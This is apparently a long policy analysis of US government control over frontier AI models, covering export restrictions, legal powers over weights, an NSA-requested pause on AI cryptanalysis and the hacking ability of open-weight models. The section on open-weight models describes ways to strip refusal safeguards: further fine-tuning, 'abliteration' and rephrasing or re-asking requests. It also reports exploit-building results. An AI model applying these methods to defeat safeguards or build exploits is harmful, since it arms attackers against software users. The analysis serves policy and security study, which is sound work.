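- It will let them see its reports on hackers before publication.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

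Some of these promises continue work Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years, so not all of them were concessions. The early tests are degree 2 on the scale of control, and the advance warnings resemble degree 3. For Mythos 5, the government reached degree 4, because Lutnick decided which organizations could use it. Anthropic kept the weights and the revenue. It didn't say which promises involve the NSA, only that it had worked with "relevant national security agencies" as well as civilian ones.

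Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks, so that the next dispute could start from a shared measure. Under the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. But the companies would be scoring jailbreaks of their own products, and Commerce doesn't have to accept their scores.

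The episode may have made other developers more careful about cooperating. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes an unnamed lawyer who asked why a company would volunteer for government tests if it thought they were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. One reason, Kessler told the House committee, is that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's supposedly voluntary process.

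### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without being sent a letter. The release began on June 26, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5, and the strongest version, Sol, went to about 20 partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner, which goes further than OpenAI's own account. If so, officials were choosing the users without any legal order. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes the company's complaint that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

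Federal agencies evaluated the model in the meantime, and OpenAI began the general release on July 9, according to Quartz (2026). The delay counts somewhat against the theory that the administration was targeting only Anthropic, since OpenAI had much better relations with the administration. OpenAI was still treated more gently, because its release was only delayed, while customers already relying on Anthropic's model lost access to it.

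Anthropic's customers also had a letter to challenge in court, which OpenAI's did not.

### How far export law could go

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to strike down the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department cited two legal grounds. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might end up with military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm sees some factual basis for that worry but no precedent for using the second ground to restrict every foreigner in the world.

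The larger problem is that using a model may not be an export. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which relies on distillation. A rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. But the export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an expert could laboriously work out the source code from it. According to the essay, it is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently.

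Rozenshtein, a law professor, was somewhat more favorable to the government. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items, so a model's answers might count as technology. Even then, Commerce would have to explain why it blocked all the answers rather than only the dangerous ones. Free speech is another obstacle, because courts treated published computer code as protected speech in the 1990s disputes over encryption exports.

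Export law fits weights much better than it fits access, because weights are the technology itself. Commerce could require a license before a company sent them abroad or let foreign employees handle them. This would be close to degree 5, except that nationality rather than a security clearance would determine who could handle the weights. But export law only lets the government restrict who gets the weights. It doesn't let the government demand a copy, although a company whose product is offline may be willing to offer one in exchange for a license.

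### Powers that could reach the weights

The Defense Production Act is the most likely way for an agency to get a copy of a model from an unwilling company. Under this 1950 law, the president can make companies accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders, and can direct materials, services and facilities to national defense. An agency could try to use such an order to get a copy to run on its own network. The company might object that it sells access to the model and not its weights, since the regulations let suppliers reject orders for things they don't supply. That objection would be weaker if the company had already installed copies for other government customers.

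Even if the order succeeded, the company would be paid and would keep its own copy of the weights. To control civilian sales too, the president would have to find that the weights were scarce and essential to defense, and they are hard to call scarce when they can be copied in an afternoon. Computing power is easier to call scarce, so the plan in *AI 2027* to use the act on data centers fits the law better than taking weights would. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

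Emergency economic powers reach further than export law in covering services and many kinds of dealings with foreigners. The Treasury already uses them to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the president must first declare an emergency over a foreign threat, and the law exempts "informational materials", which arguably include Fable and its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review. The power to confiscate property applies only during armed conflict or after an attack, and only to the property of foreigners involved. The president could use this law to stop Anthropic from serving customers in China, but not to take Anthropic's weights.

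Invention secrecy orders are narrower still. When an inventor applies for a patent, a defense agency can ask the patent office to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent for a year at a time. The inventor can't publish the invention but can claim compensation. An order could cover a new code-breaking method if a company tried to patent it. AI companies keep their weights as trade secrets, however, and the office can't issue an order if a company doesn't apply for a patent. A secrecy order also doesn't give the agency a working model.

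Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. A model that Anthropic trains with its own money for its own customers meets none of these conditions, but a version that its engineers trained further for the NSA might meet one if the contract gave the agency enough control. The NSA could then classify that version, limit it to people with security clearances and even hold the only copy, while Anthropic continued to sell the original.

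Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes certain information about them secret no matter who produced it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI models, and would have to if it wanted all research on them to be secret from the start. The First Amendment would still protect much of what researchers publish.

None of these five powers would let an agency take the only copy of a model that a company had built for itself. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. If Congress did authorize a seizure, the Constitution would require fair payment, and investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

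## The pause in AI code-breaking research at the NSA's request

In the autumn of 2026 the NSA asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources as saying that all three stopped. As far as outsiders know, no official invoked export rules or any other legal power. The government had taken finished models off the market in June, but this request applied to a line of research, including results nobody had found yet.

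### Why a weakness in the mathematics is harder to fix

When a customer logs in to her bank, encryption protects her password with a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to undo without a secret key. In RSA, one of the two methods behind most secure web traffic, undoing it means finding the two very large prime numbers that were multiplied together. The other method uses points on elliptic curves. Mathematicians believe that both problems are hard but haven't proved it. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI might break methods that rest on such assumptions.

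A software maker can often fix a flaw with a small patch, but a mathematical shortcut for breaking a cryptographic method affects every program that uses the method, even those written without mistakes. The remedy is usually to switch to a different method, and a browser can't use a new one with a bank's website until the bank's computers support it too. Replacing the method in every website, card reader and military radio takes years.

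Replacements already exist because cryptographers have long worried that a large quantum computer, if built, could break both methods. A June order set targets of 2030 and 2031 for moving the most valuable federal systems to this "post-quantum" encryption, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). National security systems have until 2035, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Switching doesn't protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later, as quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

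### The attack on HAWK

AI had already broken one encryption-related method that summer, though nobody was using it yet. The method, HAWK, was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or software update and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was supposed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on it that Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

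The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 would mean an attacker needs about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, or 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Nobody lost any data, and the United States avoided adopting a bad standard. Cryptographers have long tested methods by publishing them and inviting others to attack them. But publishing an attack is harmless only while the method isn't in use. Elliptic curves are widely used, so an equally good attack on them would let any spy who had recorded traffic they protect decrypt it.

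### Three companies stop

The administration and the companies had been discussing encryption privately since the summer, according to VandeHei. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in encryption that people use and reported them to the government. The companies won't give exact dates, so it isn't clear how long they waited before telling the government.

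Anthropic's code-breaking research has been on hold since October, one of the Reuters sources said. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported. He gave the instruction in mid-November and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Google nearly halted its own work the same month.

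"Pause" may be too strong a word. VandeHei wasn't sure that every company had complied. According to Faisal's summary, The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted the companies to limit further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. So most researchers may have stopped while a few continued in coordination with the NSA.

Anthropic also published four papers about attacking encryption on November 30, well into its own pause. They describe a quantum algorithm for attacking lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says the attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions". The NSA still hasn't announced any plans to drop ML-KEM. Perhaps Anthropic finished the work before October, or perhaps the agency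 didn't object to papers about an attack that no existing quantum computer could run.

On December 2 the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. The same day the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, endorsed the advice. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such an NSA warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

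None of the agencies named the affected method, and Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell below $52,000 as people guessed which one it was. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to reassure people with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", don't affect the post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also promised to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

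### What the models may have found

Most of the clues point to elliptic curves, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected encryption library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that an ordinary computer, not a quantum one, might be able to attack 256-bit curves. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that someone had broken P-256, a curve used across much of the internet. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. But the Financial Times' sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the most common form of RSA.

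This is weak evidence, and the word "broken" may make it sound more alarming than it is. Cryptographers call a method broken once somebody finds an attack that takes fewer steps than the designers promised, even if the attack is still far too long for anyone to carry out. That meaning fits VandeHei's account, in which the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If an attack needed a vast data center, a few governments and companies would be able to use it long before criminals could.

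The discovery is probably real. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid. His confirmation isn't fully independent, because the center is part of GCHQ and the NSA briefed it, but its staff can judge the mathematics.

Soghoian, a security researcher, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency describes itself as the largest American employer of mathematicians, and almost nothing about its code-breaking since the Second World War is public. He argues that if it had found the same weaknesses years ago and kept them for spying, it could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive migration by disclosing them then. There is no public evidence that the NSA had found them, and only people with access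 to classified information could say whether it had.

### The proposed rules

The NSA has sent the companies draft rules, according to Reuters. One would require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The government often requires clearances for private employees working on its contracts but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The companies, which employ experts from all over the world, would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own results if those results were classified. Under current classification rules, the government can classify results only if it owns or controls them, perhaps through a contract with the company.

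Another proposal would give the agency a first look at any significant finding in AI code-breaking. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings without such a rule, so the rule would matter most for a company that wanted to publish or to tell the people who run the affected systems before telling the agency.

A first look would also give the NSA a role that nobody reviews. Soghoian thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which reviews software flaws, probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If so, the agency could learn of an attack from a company, ask the company to keep quiet, and use the attack for years. In December the agency warned the public sooner than the companies expected, which is slight evidence against this fear. But two companies had found weaknesses separately, so the agency had little reason to think it could keep them secret.

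The NSA also wants to limit how far paying customers can use commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. In their joint statement, the companies have already promised safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In principle, people can still check whether their own software uses encryption correctly, which is where most mistakes happen. But a filter will have trouble distinguishing an engineer who tests her company's product from an attacker who tests somebody else's.

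Reuters couldn't establish whether the NSA means these rules as formal requirements, who would impose and enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The Commerce Department, which has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography and showed in June that it could shut down a model, may have no role this time. Rules limited to three companies would miss startups and universities, but applying them to everyone would need much clearer legal authority than a request does.

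### Is the pause worth it?

Sam Altman of OpenAI supports the government's authority here. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called encryption a "special case" because of the government's strong interest in it, and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". In June he had called the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 "bad news". But one can accept that officials should decide and still think they are deciding badly. The day before the broadcast, OpenAI and Anthropic had pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Johnson (2026) reads this as an argument against restricting research in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

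Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, also thinks nobody can contain mathematical discoveries within one country or a handful of companies, so slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making them. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources complained that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but it isn't obvious that the company would benefit if her view prevailed.

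Goldwasser accepts that researchers may have to hold back a discovery while others assess it and put protections in place. This gives defenders of the pause their best reply. The NSA could say that if disclosure can wait while people migrate, perhaps the research should wait too, because otherwise a company may turn a theoretical weakness into a working attack, and China may steal it before the banks have switched.

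The size of this benefit depends on three numbers. Suppose a secret has to last *x* years, the move to new encryption takes *y* years, and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years. Some secrets come out too early if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

A foreign ministry might want its cables to stay secret for ten years and need five years to switch to a new encryption method. It would then be safe only if nobody could break the old method for fifteen years. Delaying an adversary by three months adds only that much to *z*, which leaves nearly all of the problem in place. The delay helps a company like Cloudflare more, since it plans to finish switching in 2027 and may have few secrets that need to last a decade.

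The pause also can't slow down an adversary who finds the weakness alone, so it helps only against one who would have stolen the result. It is hard to guess how much longer such a thief would need without it. A Chinese model that matches the American ones in 90 days still needs somebody to point it at the right problem, and two years of expert review had missed the attack on HAWK. On the other hand, everyone now knows there is something to find. Valsorda worked out a likely target from the NSA's guidance, which foreign agencies can read too. The agencies may have had to give this hint, since few organizations would rush an expensive upgrade without a reason, but it probably used up some of the time the pause was supposed to save.

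The pause also has a drawback for defenders. Governments and companies are hurrying to adopt post-quantum methods that have had much less scrutiny than RSA. It is far better to find a serious weakness before a method is adopted, as HAWK's designers did. It isn't clear whether the pause covers such testing. Faisal relays a New York Times report that the NSA has spent recent months running its own AI tests of encryption standards and has guarded the results closely. Those tests might catch a bad standard, but outsiders would have to trust the agency to tell them.

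On balance, the case for keeping the attack methods secret for a while is good, and few of the critics dispute it. The case for stopping the research is weaker, but would improve if Chinese developers turned out to be years behind, or if spies had already been caught inside an American company's mathematics team.

### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The NSA has fought over public cryptography before. Hardly anyone outside governments did serious research on codes until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key encryption, which includes RSA. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, but lifted the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before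 publication. The agency could ask for changes but couldn't require them. Davida, who was a member of the group, dissented.

Many researchers cooperated, and the NSA seldom objected. One time it did object, the paper became public anyway. In 1989 Xerox sent the agency a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside readers, and the programmer John Gilmore got one and posted it on the internet.

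The 2026 request is also voluntary, as far as anyone knows, but it asks researchers not to do the work at all, whereas under the old arrangement the agency only read the results. Compliance may also be higher than it was under the old review, because the best tools for this research belong to a few companies that can give their staff instructions, while the researchers in 1981 were scattered across universities.

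In the 1990s the government tried compulsion, treating strong encryption software as a munition that companies needed a license to export. Netscape So offered Americans a browser with strong encryption and everyone else a deliberately weakened version. After Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996.

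Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and an appeals panel ruled 2–1 in 1999 that the licensing rules violated the amendment. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A few months later, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left room for restrictions when national security interests are strong enough.

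By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption anyway, much the same objection that Goldwasser and Soghoian make today. The controls also left lasting security flaws. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys of the export era, and that an attacker could trick browsers into using them.

The export rules kept strong encryption from people who wanted it, whereas the proposals of 2026 concern ways of breaking encryption, and far more people will sympathize with a government that tries to keep those secret. A law against publishing an attack would still face a First Amendment challenge, probably a stronger one than the export rules faced, because a mathematical paper is closer to ordinary speech than a program is. The pause avoids this problem because the companies agreed to it, and a researcher at Google has no constitutional right to publish what Google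 wants to keep secret.

### Why the NSA went further here than with hacking

The NSA became a user of Mythos Preview after the model turned out to be very good at hacking, but it asked AI companies to pause their code-breaking research when unreleased models turned out to be good at breaking encryption. Part of the reason is surely that the NSA breaks codes itself. Soghoian calls its code-breaking successes the agency's "crown jewels", and a public discovery can destroy them, because targets will abandon an encryption method once they know it is weak. The agency also protects classified systems that depend on encryption. Its spies and its defenders might disagree about what to do with a software flaw, but both have reasons to want a new attack on elliptic curves kept quiet for now.

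Giving defenders a head start also works badly for encryption. Anthropic gave Mythos to the makers of browsers and operating systems, who fixed hundreds of flaws within months. No similarly small group can fix elliptic-curve cryptography, because everyone who uses it has to switch to another method. Telling that many people how the attack works would amount to publishing it.

A mathematical attack is also much smaller than a model. Its central idea may fit on a few pages, and a researcher can memorize it, so restricting access to the model wouldn't keep the attack secret. Security clearances therefore suit code-breaking research better than hacking in general, although a vetted insider can still steal a lot, as Peter Williams did when he sold exploits to a Russian broker.

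The companies had little to lose by pausing. Withdrawing Fable 5 cut off an enormous number of users, whereas hardly anyone was paying for attacks on elliptic curves. Chen's warning suggests that OpenAI's leaders had fears of their own, and all three companies had watched what the government did to Anthropic in June. VandeHei's report that officials have quietly rejected several models would have given them another reason to stay on good terms with the government. The pause is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would give up a product because the NSA asked.

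The pause could require the companies to give up more research over time. Chen's instruction covered any mathematical or algorithmic problem whose solution might break cryptography, and it's hard to know in advance which problems those are. The NSA might regard a new theorem about elliptic curves as an attack even if the person who proved it saw it as pure mathematics. If the restriction grew to include much of number theory, the companies would give up some of their most impressive research, and they might start asking which law requires them to do so.

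The proposals combine several degrees of control over AI code-breaking research. The NSA would see findings first (degree 3), have some say over what customers may do (part of degree 4) and limit the work to cleared people (degree 5). None of the reported proposals would give the agency a model's weights, and the companies could keep selling the same models for all other uses.

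## Open-weight models and the limits of custody

The NSA could ask Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause their code-breaking research because each company controlled its own models. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the Chinese companies behind the best open-weight models, publish their weights, after which no one could stop the models from being used, even if asked. An agency that took custody of an American model would therefore have exclusive access to its capabilities only until an open-weight model matched them. The value of custody depends on how long that takes and on what everyone does in the meantime.

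### How far behind the open models are

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model overall. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares its score on a general index of AI ability with those of closed models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because it is measured up to the current date and grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

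The gap looks about twice as long in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open model, 160. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the closed models with the closest scores: GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. In mid-October GLM-5.3 was therefore about six to seven months behind the best closed models, which had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

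CAISI's parent institute, NIST, put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The two estimates may differ less than they seem to, because Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, four or five months after the closed models closest to it on the index, while Lee and Barry counted up to October.

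The hacking gap is probably still longer than the general one. Epoch AI found an average general gap of four months in the first part of 2026. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. If Chinese developers train partly on American models' answers, they would have fewer answers about hacking to learn from, because those models refuse many hacking requests.

The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models seems to have narrowed since 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the two it tested in mid-2026. But those two matched only closed models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest improvements AISI had seen.

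### What the open models can do

No public hacking test of Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to exist yet, but the British and American institutes jointly tested its predecessor, Kimi K3, in July. The test used 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In each task, the model is told what the flaw is and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models ran code of their choice in about 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did.

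Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to take over in April. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability. That comparison is fair for an intelligence agency, which might get such a version. A criminal would be choosing between Kimi K3 and the public versions of the American models, which block much of this work, and may find Kimi K3 more useful even though it is weaker.

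GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and is stronger. AsiaOne reports that it turned flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its case for closed models is stronger if a free rival looks dangerous. But NIST also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and the model got the best result of any open model tested by the security firm Irregular, completing 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so its scores on well-known flaws may partly reflect memorization.

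The most practical test involved Firefox, whose makers publish fixes in its source code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backward from those fixes to the flaws. The model built working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could copy files from a Firefox user's computer just by getting the user to visit a malicious website.

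### Why nobody can recall a published model

When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off worldwide in an evening because every copy ran under its control. Z.ai could stop offering GLM-5.3 on its own service, but other people's copies would keep working. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters and a license that lets anyone copy and change it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

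Someone who runs a private copy also avoids the developer's filters, records and account bans. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the previous version, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not monitor the tests.

The remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse, which more training can undo. A user can train the model a little further on examples in which it answers forbidden requests. Another method, called abliteration, is to compare the model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it answers, find the pattern that goes with refusal, and edit the weights so that the model can't produce it. Both methods leave most of the model's other abilities intact.

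Often the user doesn't need to go to that trouble. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused to write an exploit when the task didn't mention one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in the British tests, but the testers got past this by asking again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

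### What a seven-month lead is worth

In June the security newsletter Risky Business concluded in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that there seems to be little point in arguing about who may use such a model now if everyone will soon have one. An example with invented numbers shows where this is right.

Suppose that on January 1 an American company finishes a model that can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. On August 1 a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Software makers with such a model can fix 1,000 of the flaws a month. The NSA wants 100 good exploits and gets them in the first days of January.

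If the NSA has sole custody and keeps its findings secret, nearly all its exploits still work in August, since outsiders would find about three of them at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year. The agency has seven months to get into foreign ministries and set up other ways back in, so it may still have access long after somebody fixes the original flaw. But the software makers have fixed almost nothing by August 1, when anyone can download a model that finds the flaws. The makers can download it too, but they need ten more months to catch up.

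If the software makers have the model and the NSA doesn't, the makers fix 7,000 flaws by August and the rest by the end of October. The NSA loses its 100 exploits and can't use the model to check classified networks for weaknesses that foreign spies will be able to find in August.

If both the NSA and the makers have the model, and the NSA's exploits use a random sample of the flaws, the makers fix about 70 of the 100 flaws the NSA is using by August, without knowing that it was using them. Those 70 remain usable for three and a half months on average, so the agency loses much, but far from all, of what it would get from custody.

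The defenders' loss is larger than the count of missing repairs suggests, because they also stay exposed for longer. Suppose *N* flaws are open when the public model arrives and makers fix *f* a month. Adding up the flaws still open at each moment until the last repair gives a total exposure of

*N*² / 2*f*.

With 10,000 open flaws and 1,000 repairs a month, total exposure is 50,000 flaw-months. A seven-month head start reduces the number of open flaws to 3,000 and the exposure to 4,500 flaw-months, a 91% reduction by this measure.

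That result depends on fast repairs. If the makers fixed only 100 flaws a month, they would fix 700 before August, and the head start would reduce the exposure by 14%. The open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports were closer to this slow case at first. The Firefox test also shows how cheaply an attacker can use a published fix to attack people who haven't installed it.

The NSA could keep custody of the model and report the other 9,900 flaws to the software makers. But it would have to search a lot of software that its targets don't use, and the makers would have to check the reports and write the patches without the model.

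Custody has some value for spying, since an agency can do a lot in seven months. It protects everyone else poorly, because attackers get their model on the same date regardless and find more unpatched flaws.

Custody could also change the length of the lead. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, withholding the American model from the public would leave them without its answers to train on, and they might need longer than seven months to catch up. But a company that could not sell its model would have less money to build the next one, which would shorten the lead.

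### Whether the spread is a disaster

The case for custody is weaker if the world can cope with a public model of this kind. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the effect would have been more like speeding up existing problems than suddenly increasing risk. By then, GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little visible harm.

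He partly reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a run of critical flaws in October, including the one in PHP. He still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. One of his better points is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit still has to set up a website and get the right people to visit it.

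The evidence doesn't yet settle this, because a month or two is a short time and a competent spy's break-in may stay hidden for years. The PHP flaw is weak evidence about open models, since several of the people who found it had used a closed model.

### What an agency keeps after the model spreads

A large agency using the same model as everyone else would still have more computing power than most attackers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most of the American share belongs to companies rather than the NSA, but the government can rent some of it.

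More computing power allows more attempts. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did on "The Last Ones", and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success, and 44 give about 99%. Repeated attempts work well for an agency that attacks a copy of the target's software in its own laboratory, but much less well on the target's real network, where every failed attempt may set off an alarm.

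Skilled operators matter more there because they may know how the ministry's network is laid out, which official has the documents and how to avoid attention. They can also finish what a model starts. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular reports that Kimi K3 made progress on the hardest set of tasks but solved none of them. An expert might be able to continue from where the model stopped, but a beginner couldn't.

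These advantages have limits. AISI estimated that a long attack run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so a criminal gang can also afford dozens of attempts. China's 10% of the world's computing power is plenty for its intelligence services, which also have skilled operators. The advantage is therefore large over criminals but much smaller over China, the rival that American officials worry about most.

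Intelligence agencies' computers and operators are a good reason to think the agencies will still matter when open models are available, but a weak argument for custody. The NSA would have the same computers and operators if it were one of the model's many customers. Custody adds only the months of exclusive use.

### What restrictions could achieve

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. On tasks that both models reliably solved in the British tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Williams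 (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of relying on frontier models may be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban could keep a model with hidden weaknesses out of a power company, and it would be easier to impose now than after the company has built its software around the model. It would not stop a hacker from downloading the same model to attack the company. It could also hinder Cyber Command, which wants to be free to use a Chinese open model when one suits the job.

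The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. The best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models on December 3, by Raschka's count. An American replacement would reduce companies' dependence on China, but if it became as good at hacking as the best closed models, foreign hackers could download it and remove its safeguards just as easily. Hacking ability tends to come with programming skill, so Congress can't fully have both a leading American open model and a monopoly on hacking ability.

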